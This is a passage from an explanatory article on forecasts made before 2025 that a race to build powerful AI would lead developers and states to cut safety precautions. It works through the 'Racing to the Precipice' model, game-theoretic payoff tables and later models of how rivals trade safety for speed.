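# Forecasts made before 2025 that an AI race would erode safety precautions

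## What was predicted, and by whom

Between 2009 and the end of 2024, researchers, companies and policy analysts predicted that developers competing to be the first to build very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) would each take fewer precautions against disaster than they would without rivals. The idea started in a small circle of writers who studied the long-term future of AI. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) described an existing dispute between authors who wanted regulation to slow the field and others who replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete with one another. By 2024 the argument had reached Washington, where a commission that reports to Congress proposed that the US government race to build very powerful AI.

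A precaution here means anything a developer does to lower the chance of a harmful system, even though doing so takes more time or money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives examples that include testing a system's safety and security during development, studying its likely social effects before release, holding back a release, and being willing to drop a project that fails a high bar of safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Some developers now publish a safety framework, a policy that states in advance which precautions they will take at which level of dangerous capability.

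The AI that the forecasters had in mind is usually called either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which is far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Authors define these terms differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reserve "AGI" for systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Some of the earliest authors just wrote "AI".

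### Why competition would lower precautions

The argument begins with the large advantage of being first. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) supposed that AI able to do AI research would design its own successors, greatly speeding up progress. A state only a few months ahead when this began might soon be many generations of technology ahead, enough to disarm even a nuclear-armed rival. Leads of a few months or more are not unusual. The first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964.

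Askell and colleagues write that a company that moves first can gain patents and trade secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. They also concede that there may be no first-mover advantage. A company that enters a market late can learn from the front runner's research and has a clearer view of the regulations. If these benefits are large, speed is worth less and companies have less reason to skimp on safety.

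Precautions take time. Shulman and Armstrong give the example of computing power. With more of it, AI systems can run faster or in many more copies, which speeds up the work but makes it impossible for people to supervise it in detail. A developer that insists on detailed supervision has to go slower. It may also never earn back what it spends on precautions, because customers can hardly judge how safe a complicated AI system is, as Askell and colleagues point out, and much of the harm from an unsafe one would fall on people who never bought it.

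Rivals could in principle agree to be careful, but each would need to know that the others were keeping to the agreement. Nuclear weapons require rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment that inspectors can look for. AI research, Shulman and Armstrong wrote, needs only skilled people and computing hardware, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers all over a country. Punishing a cheat afterwards might not work, because the cheat could by then be powerful enough to ignore the punishment. This part of the argument now looks weaker than the rest, since the most advanced systems require very large data centres. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, thought that a state could hardly hide a project to build superintelligence.

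Together, these conditions produce what the literature calls a race to the bottom on safety, in which each competitor cuts precautions because the others do or might, until all of them take fewer precautions than they would like everyone to take. This can happen even if no competitor is reckless. But Shulman and Armstrong expected that the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitudes to it, would be the most likely to take the lead.

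Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability law and customers make established industries bear more of the cost of their own safety failures. OpenAI similarly wrote in its post about their paper that races to the bottom generally arise where outside regulation is weak or missing. A government that regulated AI well enough could therefore stop the prediction from coming true.

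### A worked example

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard illustration in game theory of how two parties can end up with a result that neither wants. In the original story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells, a prosecutor questions two accomplices separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both confessed.

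The players are now two AI developers, A and B. Each can keep its precautions or cut them. Higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps precautions | B cuts precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps precautions** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A cuts precautions** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

The numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them for the closely related choice of whether to race at all. Only the order of the numbers matters. If B keeps its precautions, A gets 3 if it does the same and 4 if it cuts them, since it will probably finish first. If B cuts its precautions, A gets 0 if it stays careful, because it loses the race, and 2 if it cuts as well. A therefore does better by cutting in either case. B faces the same choice, so both cut and get 2 when they could have had 3.

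The bad outcome is also stable, because if A alone went back to being careful, it would fall from 2 to 0. An outcome in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. Mutual care is not an equilibrium in this table, because either developer could move from 3 to 4 by being the only one to cut precautions.

Askell and colleagues offer a simple way to check whether it would help if A trusted B. If A thinks B will keep its precautions with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* from keeping its own and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 2, from cutting them. Keeping them is better only if *p* is greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability, so trust alone doesn't change A's choice. But if fines or lost customers reduce the payoff for being the only one to cut from 4 to 2.5, cutting is worth 0.5*p* + 2, and A does better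 to keep its precautions once it is more than 80% sure that B will. In this example, keeping precautions is the better choice only when there is both regulation and trust.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the table as the view of people who favour racing, and then argue against it. The dilemma depends on the 4, the payoff for cutting precautions alone. If a hurried system is likely to ruin its own builder, that payoff may be lower than the payoff for mutual care, and the dilemma disappears. Askell and colleagues add that real developers choose among many degrees of caution, may cut corners without noticing, and deal with each other repeatedly. Repeated dealings usually make cooperation easier, so a single-round model probably overstates the problem.

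### Four groups of claims

The works from before 2025 vary widely. Some are formal models, which are mathematical descriptions of a race used to calculate how much risk the competitors will accept. The best known, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), says that each team has an incentive "to finish first – by skimping on safety precautions if need be". Such a model shows what follows from its assumptions but provides no evidence that they hold.

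A larger group consists of general warnings in prose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, a list drawn up around a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, call on teams to cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, shared this worry and also worried about the effect of talking about a race. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Askell and colleagues also belong in this group, although they expressly declined to make predictions and said their paper analyzed the more pessimistic scenarios.

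In 2024 the discussion turned to what the United States should do. One camp argued that an American lead would protect safety, since a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down when it needs to. Its best-known text is *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Opponents such as Katzke and Futerman warned against a national AGI project, a programme that a government funds or directs to build AGI before other states do. Both camps thought a close race was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether trying to win would make the race less close or cause it.

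### Timeline, 2009 to 2024

- 2009: Shulman compared the control of advanced AI with the control of nuclear weapons.
- April 2011: Shulman and Armstrong argued that an arms race between states might leave no room for caution.
- October 2013: Armstrong and colleagues released their model as a report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The journal *AI & Society* printed it in 2016.
- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow world domination.
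- 2017: The Future of Life Institute published its principles, including the one on avoiding races.
- August 2017: Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, discussed that principle for the same institute.
- November 2017: Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their paper on the rhetoric and the reality of a race, for a conference the following year.
- 2018: OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.
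- May 2018: Richard Danzig, in *Technology Roulette*, warned that militaries in pursuit of technological superiority could lose control of what they build.
- July 2019: Askell and colleagues analysed the incentives of AI companies to skimp on safety.
- November 2022: *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, took up the concern that states will deploy AI hastily, before enough research and testing.
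- 2023: Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argued that racing trades safety for competitive advantage.
- June 2024: Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*.
- July 2024: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in the *Washington Post* that a democratic vision for AI must prevail over an authoritarian one.
- October 2024: Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in *Machines of Loving Grace* for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve military superiority.
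- November 2024: The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, in order to acquire AGI.
- December 2024: Katzke and Futerman published their case against such a race.

### States, companies and "teams"

These authors had different competitors in mind. Shulman and Armstrong wrote about states. A commenter on their posted summary asked whether a corporate arms race also deserved consideration, and suggested IBM. The players in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another formal model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, are also states, and nearly everyone in the 2024 dispute was thinking of the United States and China. Askell and colleagues wrote about companies, as did Conn, who described the rewards of being first as money, prestige and market power. Armstrong and colleagues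 referred only to "teams", which could be laboratories or governments.

What could keep safety precautions from eroding depends on whether the race is between companies or countries. A government can fine a company or hold it liable for damage, which is how other industries came to behave better. No authority has that power over the United States and China, so they would have to rely on agreements that each could check. The two kinds of race can also intensify each other. Companies can generally move to another country, as Askell and colleagues note, so a government that regulates them strictly may worry about losing them.

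### Three claims that often run together

People who warn about an AI race usually claim that a race exists, that it lowers precautions, and that lower precautions cause disaster, though each of these claims can be true without the others.

Whether a race exists depends partly on the meaning of the word. For Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, an actor is racing to AGI if it makes decisions about AI development primarily to get there faster than others. In July 2025, they did not think a race to AGI was under way by that definition, despite the talk of one. Askell and colleagues allow for a looser kind of race with no finish line, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated the story of a race as a risk separate from any actual race.

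A race does not have to lower precautions. Drug companies compete hard and still test their products because the law requires it. And a developer with no rivals may test too little if it is overconfident about its own system. So if a company shortens its safety tests, that alone does not show that competition was the reason.

The claim that fewer precautions would lead to disaster depends on separate arguments about how hard it is to control very capable AI. Authors who wrote about races mostly took those arguments from elsewhere. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the probability of disaster rises as the winning team takes fewer precautions. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would make a loss of control more likely, but take no position on how likely it is. A developer could therefore cut its precautions under pressure from rivals, as these authors feared, and cause no disaster, either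 through luck or because the danger was smaller than they supposed.

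## The "Racing to the precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice*, an eight-page 2013 report by Armstrong and colleagues, calculates how much safety competing teams would choose if each considered only its own expected result, and how likely a disaster would then be. Armstrong and colleagues had AI in mind, but the mathematics would apply to any technology where reaching the goal first brings a large advantage.

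### The set-up

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

If the winning team's safety level is *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losing teams' precautions don't affect this risk, because only the winner's AI can do harm.

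Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

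The quantity µ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on precautions. Dropping all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score. If µ is 0.5, no two teams differ in capability by more than half a point, so a reckless team can beat a careful one, however capable. If µ is 10, the more capable team usually wins whatever the others do about safety.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, and both choose a safety level of 0.8. A wins by 0.1 to −0.2, with a 20% chance of disaster. B could win instead by cutting its safety level to just under 0.5, which would give it a roughly even chance of avoiding disaster. If enmity is 1, B gets nothing from A's success, so it does better by cutting safety. If enmity is 0.2, B can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from letting A win, which is more than the 0.5 or so it could get by cutting safety.

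If team B cuts safety, team A has a reason to cut it too. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams end up in a Nash equilibrium. They suggest that teams might reach it gradually, with each repeatedly reducing its safety a little in response to the others.

### How much safety the teams choose

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

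In the **no information** case, teams don't know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Since all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

Now let one team lower its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing, which costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so

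*s* = µ/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety. The same cap applies to the formulas below.

**Private information.** A team that knows its own capability, *x*, can adjust its precautions to it. Armstrong and colleagues look for a rule *s*(*x*) that all teams follow, and assume that a more capable team always ends up with a higher score. A team then wins if all *n* − 1 of its rivals are less capable, which has a probability of (*x*/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. A small cut in safety would let it overtake rivals that are slightly more capable. Setting the value of those extra wins equal to the added risk gives

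*se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′),

where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. A straight line through zero solves this equation:

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).

With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. A strong team can be careful and still have a good chance of winning, but a weak team would rarely win even with full precautions, so it has little to lose by cutting them.

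**Public information.** If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the lead, Δ (delta), which is the difference in capability between the front runner and the next team. To overtake a front runner with safety level *s*, the laggard has to go slightly below *s* − Δ, and that is also its chance of success if it wins. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard stops being tempted when these two amounts are equal, which happens when

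*s* = Δ/*e*.

If the front runner chose a safety level higher than its lead divided by the enmity, the laggard would undercut it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the front runner can choose a safety level of up to 0.4, and doubling the lead would double that limit. Once the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the front runner takes every precaution and still wins. This formula is a simple mathematical version of the idea that a competitor far ahead can be careful without losing.

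*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies a more general model and also gives the laggard's level of precaution, which is 1 − *e* times the leader's. In the example just given, the laggard chooses 0.2. At an enmity of 1, the laggard takes no precautions, however far behind it is, and still loses.

### The chance of disaster

Capabilities are random, so the overall chance of disaster is an average over their possible values. When teams have no information about capabilities, they all choose the same safety level *s*, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

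With private information, the winner is the most capable of the *n* teams, and its average capability is *n*µ/(*n* + 1). With public information, the average lead is µ/(*n* + 1). As long as no team reaches the cap on safety, putting these averages into the formulas for *s* gives the chance of disaster. For larger µ, some winners reach total safety and the formulas change. In the table, *K* stands for *en* − *e* + 1.

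| What teams know | Chance of disaster at low µ | Chance of disaster at higher µ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(*en*), if µ < *en* | 0 |
| Their own | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*K*), if µ < *K* | *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if µ < *e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) |

In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner's capability averages 2/3 and its safety level is half its capability, so the chance of disaster is 67%. If both capabilities are public, the lead and the leader's safety level both average 1/3, so the chance is again 67%. The next table adds three variations.

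| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These percentages follow from values of *n*, *e* and µ chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so they are not estimates of the danger from real AI.

### What raises and lowers the risk

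A higher µ makes the race safer whatever the teams know, because skimping on precautions then gives a team less of an advantage. When µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change µ, since the technology largely determines it. Their one suggestion was to steer research towards approaches where taking risks gives a team little advantage.

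Lower enmity also reduces the risk. In the table, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the risk for two uninformed teams and cuts it from 67% to 42% if capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues saw more room for action on enmity, because nations and groups could build trust, share discoveries, merge their projects or agree on common aims. They added that teams that cooperated in these ways might also agree to take more precautions than they would at the equilibrium.

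Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. More competitors means a smaller average lead and, for uninformed teams, a smaller chance of winning, so each has less reason to be careful. But with private information and a high µ, extra teams can make the race safer. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. At µ = 5, the same change lowers it from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks when capabilities are private, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues still said that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and in most cases they preferred that groups merge.

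"Racing to the precipice" reports the surprising result that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, two uninformed teams both choose a safety level of 0.5. If each team learns its own capability, even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, and any weaker team chooses less. Weak teams cut their precautions because they know they are weak, and stronger teams cut theirs to stay ahead of the weak ones.

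Making all capabilities public can raise or lower the risk. If the two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the stronger one chooses a safety level of 0.45 when capabilities are private. When they are public, it chooses only 0.3, because it knows that its rival is close behind. If the weaker team's capability is only 0.1, making capabilities public raises the stronger team's safety level from 0.45 to 0.8.

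Enmity and µ determine which effect is larger. At an enmity of 1, public information is never safer on average than private information, and the two are equally dangerous for any number of teams when µ is 1 or less. At lower enmity, public information can be safer if µ is low, as the third row of the table shows. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, private information is safer once µ is above about 1.67.

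At high values of µ, private information is much safer than public information. With private information, a reckless team can win only if every team is weak, while with public information the top two teams only have to be close in capability. At an enmity of 1 and µ = 10, the risk for two teams is 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information.

Armstrong and colleagues present their result as a special case of what philosophers call an information hazard, which is true information that does harm by spreading. They suggest that teams should share more of what they know when enmity and µ are both low, and keep it secret when either is high. But they warn that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to reach agreements. EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI race* warns that the model itself could have this effect, because teams might adopt a culture of secrecy and trust each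 other less if people come to believe that ignorance is safer.

The practical advice is hard to use because secrecy, which lowers the risk at a fixed level of enmity, might also raise the enmity. The model can't be used to weigh the two effects, since *e* stays the same whatever the teams do.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The model's central assumption is that each point of safety lowers a team's score by one point and does nothing to help it win. In practice, some safety work also makes a system more reliable and easier to sell, and a company with a record of accidents may lose customers. To that extent, a team can be careful without falling behind.

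Armstrong and colleagues assume a trade-off between safety and competitive advantage when they define a team's score as *c* − *s*. They then derive how much safety teams would give up if it exists. Other authors sometimes cite the model as support for the assumption itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, list it among works that argue that racing means sacrificing some safety for a competitive advantage.

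Each team also chooses its safety level only once. Real developers make such decisions over years and can change course when a rival makes an announcement or a test goes badly. A team that came to believe it was close to a dangerous system might become far more careful than it was at the start. Later models allow for this. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every date, and for some levels of risk both racing and a slower pace are equilibria.

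All teams in the 2013 model feel the same enmity towards each other, but a real laboratory might fear a foreign government much more than a domestic competitor. In the derivation for public information, the front runner's safety depends on whether the laggard is tempted to overtake, so the *e* in Δ/*e* is the laggard's enmity. A front runner with no hostility towards anyone would still have to cut its precautions if a hostile rival were close behind.

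In the model, the teams' capabilities are also independent of each other. Real AI researchers read each other's papers and move between employers, which probably brings the leading teams closer together than random draws would. When teams know each other's capabilities, these smaller gaps would make the race more dangerous than the formulas suggest.

In the model, every team knows how risky its choices are, and all the teams agree on the risk. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.7, for example, knows that it faces a 30% chance of disaster. The model therefore leaves out Shulman and Armstrong's worry that the most optimistic competitors would take the lead. With the risk known, a developer without rivals would always choose total safety, since it would gain nothing from less, so all the danger in the model comes from competition. An overconfident monopolist couldn't cause a disaster, and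 a team that took every precaution couldn't fail anyway, because a safety level of 1 removes the risk completely.

The model's payoff scale limits how bad a disaster can be. When enmity (*e*) is 1, a team that is sure to lose a safe race is no worse off in a disaster, since it gets 0 either way. Someone who thinks that an uncontrolled AI would be far worse than defeat would have to choose a much lower value of *e*, which makes the race safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between countries, gives disaster a separate penalty that can exceed the value of winning safely. Bova and colleagues point out that the disaster in the 2013 model could be one that society recovers from, as long as it is equally bad for all the competitors, for instance because it leads to a complete ban on the technology.

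Finally, nobody regulates the race in the model. Bova and colleagues show how adding a windfall clause would change the result. Under such a clause, companies promise in advance to give away a large share of any extraordinary profits from AI. Losing the race then matters less, because much of the winner's gain goes to causes that the losers may value too.

In their version, the clause lowers the effective enmity. The front runner with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chose a safety level of 0.4. If the winner must give away half its profits, and the companies regard those donations as only 20% as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls to about 0.28 and the front runner's safety level rises to 0.72. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the clause may be hard to enforce, because a company with such a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise.

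### Criticism of a certain winner

The most detailed published criticism comes from Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair's breadth. A tiny cut in safety can therefore decide the whole race. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that research involves too much luck for this. In their model of two competing states, a higher score only makes victory more likely. If the scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

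exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. As *m* grows without limit, the race turns into the one that Armstrong and colleagues described, and the leader's safety level again becomes Δ/*e*.

Less decisive races are generally safer, because a state that cuts its precautions takes on a definite risk for an uncertain gain. The result about information also changes in less decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information was safer than private information until *m* rose above about 6, when it became more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the leading state quickly becomes more careful as the race becomes less decisive, and its rival follows. States that can't see each other's capabilities adjust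 more slowly. As in the 2013 model, complete ignorance was at least as safe as private information.

At a decisiveness of 6, luck still matters a lot when scores are close, and a state that is 0.1 ahead wins only 65% of the time. But if two states are equally capable and one drops all its precautions while the other keeps all of them, the reckless one wins more than 99% of the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, but suggest that it rises as a technology matures. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American and British governments had come to believe that additional effort would bring success.

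"Racing to the precipice" also uses Cold War cases to illustrate both effects of information. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them rapidly. By 1961, when the United States learned of the mistake, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, however, showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. These cases fit the theory loosely, because they show a government building more or moving faster but not how many precautions it gave up.

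In an earlier summary of this work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager were blunter and wrote that the 2013 results depended on "two unrealistic assumptions". They observed that the top AI laboratories regularly published their results yet continued to invest heavily in safety research, and thought this contradicted the model's predictions. This is weak evidence against the model, which allows for a great deal of safety, even total safety, if enmity is low, if capability matters much more than skimping on safety, or if the leader is far enough ahead. We also can't infer from a laboratory's spending on safety research how cautious it would be on the verge of winning.

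The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing team might test or deploy something dangerous too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well, the race became more dangerous, because each side bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and has more reason to rely on the other's care. Allowing for luck has the opposite effect, making the race safer than the 2013 formulas suggest.

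Armstrong and colleagues had anticipated some of this in a footnote, which lists refinements that others could make, including uncertain information about capabilities, different levels of enmity, uncertainty about the final outcome and a process that unfolds over time. They thought the simple model was enough to provide useful insights. Bova and colleagues similarly argue that because the model is so simple, many related models would probably lead to the same main conclusions.

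That defence works better for some results than for others. Emery-Xu and colleagues still find that more enmity means less safety, whatever the states know about each other. The claim that public information is more dangerous than private information is much less robust, and it may also fail in a race with several stages. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a dynamic model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Emery-Xu and colleagues advised readers not to rely too much on any one model, including their own.

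### No countries, no dates, no measurements

Armstrong and colleagues mention nations only in passing, as one kind of group between which trust might grow, and their formulas apply equally to the United States and China or to two start-ups. The model doesn't cover when a race will begin, how long it will last or whether one is under way. It also treats the number of teams as given, so it can't explain why competitors enter or drop out.

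Armstrong and colleagues also did not try to measure the number of teams (*n*), enmity (*e*) or µ. Counting the teams would require deciding which laboratories have a serious chance of finishing first. Enmity is harder to measure because it compares a rival's success with a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Measuring µ would require knowing how much progress a developer gains by sacrificing a given amount of safety, compared with how much it gains from better researchers or more computing power. Small disagreements over these values can completely change the result. For two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, with µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% at an enmity of 1 and zero at an enmity of 0.5.

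## Later models of when rivals cut precautions

Later theorists kept the 2013 model's conflict between speed and safety but changed who competes, how often they choose and who bears the harm from an accident. In most of their models, racing still erodes precautions under some conditions, while under others competitors stay careful without outside pressure. In a few cases, a measure meant to improve safety makes things worse.

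### Repeated rounds and the risk of a setback

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled the race as a game of many rounds. Two developers compete for "AI supremacy" in some field, and each works either safely or unsafely in each round. Safe work costs *c* per round, and a developer that always works safely needs *W* rounds to finish. Unsafe work avoids the cost and is *s* times as fast, so a developer that always works unsafely needs *W*/*s* rounds. The developers share an income of *b* per round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a much larger prize, *B*, which they split if they finish together. Later researchers adapted the game for an experiment on human behaviour.

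A developer that always works unsafely has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. Someone may also discover the unsafe work, in which case the developer earns nothing for that round. Han and colleagues use this chance of discovery to represent a simple form of regulation.

The developers belong to a population, of 100 in the numerical examples, and tend to copy members who earn more rather than calculate their best strategy. Some always work safely, some always work unsafely, and others begin safely and then repeat whatever their rival did in the previous round. The model predicts which of these strategies becomes common.

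In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income earned along the way. Suppose the prize is 10,000, safe work takes 100 rounds, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. Payoffs are averaged per round, so a prize won sooner is worth more. Ignoring the small sums for income and safety costs, two safe developers get 50 each. If there were no setbacks, two unsafe developers would get 75 each, while an unsafe developer facing a safe one would get 150 and its rival nothing.

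With a 60% risk of a setback, the payoffs for cutting precautions shrink. A developer then gets 60 if it alone cuts them, 50 if both developers are careful, 30 if both cut them and 0 if it alone is careful. These payoffs rank in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Two developers do better if both are careful than if both are careless when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But safe work is more likely to spread than unsafe work only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). The second threshold is higher because a careful developer loses the whole prize when it meets a careless one. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work (*s* = 1.5), the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

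| Risk of a setback | Habit that spreads | Better for the developers as a group | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work | Harmful, because it delays the prize |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe work | Safe work | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work | None, because developers are already careful |

A bigger gain in speed moves both thresholds up. If unsafe work is three times as fast, they are 67% and 89%.

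When the risk of a setback is between 67% and 78%, the upper part of the middle range, both developers being careful is a Nash equilibrium. At a risk of 70%, a developer that cut its precautions alone would get a payoff of 45 instead of 50. Unsafe work still spreads, because a careful developer gets nothing if it wrongly expects its rival to be careful too. Developers would gain from a credible assurance that their rivals are being careful.

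Monitoring does little in a short race. In the example with a 60% setback risk, unsafe development takes over even if unsafe developers have a 50% chance of being caught in every round, because being caught forfeits only that round's small income. Han and colleagues therefore think that policy in a short race has to control the speed of development. They also find that regulation becomes necessary over a wider range of risks as the number of competitors grows, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless developer, who then wins. With enough competitors, safe development does not spread, however high the setback risk.

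If the goal is very far away, say a million rounds, developers depend on their income from each round and the prize hardly matters. Careful habits then usually spread, and monitoring has much more influence. But careful habits can spread even when all developers would earn more by being careless. Suppose the shared income is 4 per round, safe work costs 1, the setback risk is 20% and the chance of discovery is 50%. Two careful developers earn 1 each per round, and two careless ones would earn 1.2 each. But neither careful developer gains by becoming careless first, because a careless developer facing a careful one earns only 0.96. Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would raise welfare in cases like this.

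That conclusion depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. The short-race results still hold if a setback also hurts the other competitors, but the measure excludes harm to people outside the race. A government worried about the public could reasonably enforce precautions at a much lower risk than these thresholds suggest.

The copying process also requires a series of races with visible winners. It therefore fits companies competing over one product after another better than a single race to superintelligence, where there would be no earlier winner to copy.

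### A laggard with a reason to gamble

Han and colleagues' developers all start from the same position. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race between two states in which one may be ahead. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. In every period, it can wait or deploy any version of the technology it knows how to build.

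A state is more likely to win if it deploys a more powerful version. But deploying at the limit of its knowledge is more likely to cause a disaster than deploying a weaker version, which it understands better. At level 3 the state has mastered the technology and the risk disappears. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is again enmity, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Since *e* is below 1, each state would rather lose than see a disaster.

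In one of the draft's examples, deploying at the limit of one's knowledge carries an 11% risk of disaster, and deploying one level below the limit carries a 1% risk. A laggard at level 1 has only one version to deploy, so deploying means accepting the 11% risk. If it waits, it may well lose, which a hostile state finds almost as bad as a disaster. It will therefore deploy as long as its inferior version has a decent chance of winning. If the laggard reaches level 2 before deploying, it can deploy an equally powerful version at a risk of only 1%, so catching up lowers the risk that both sides share.

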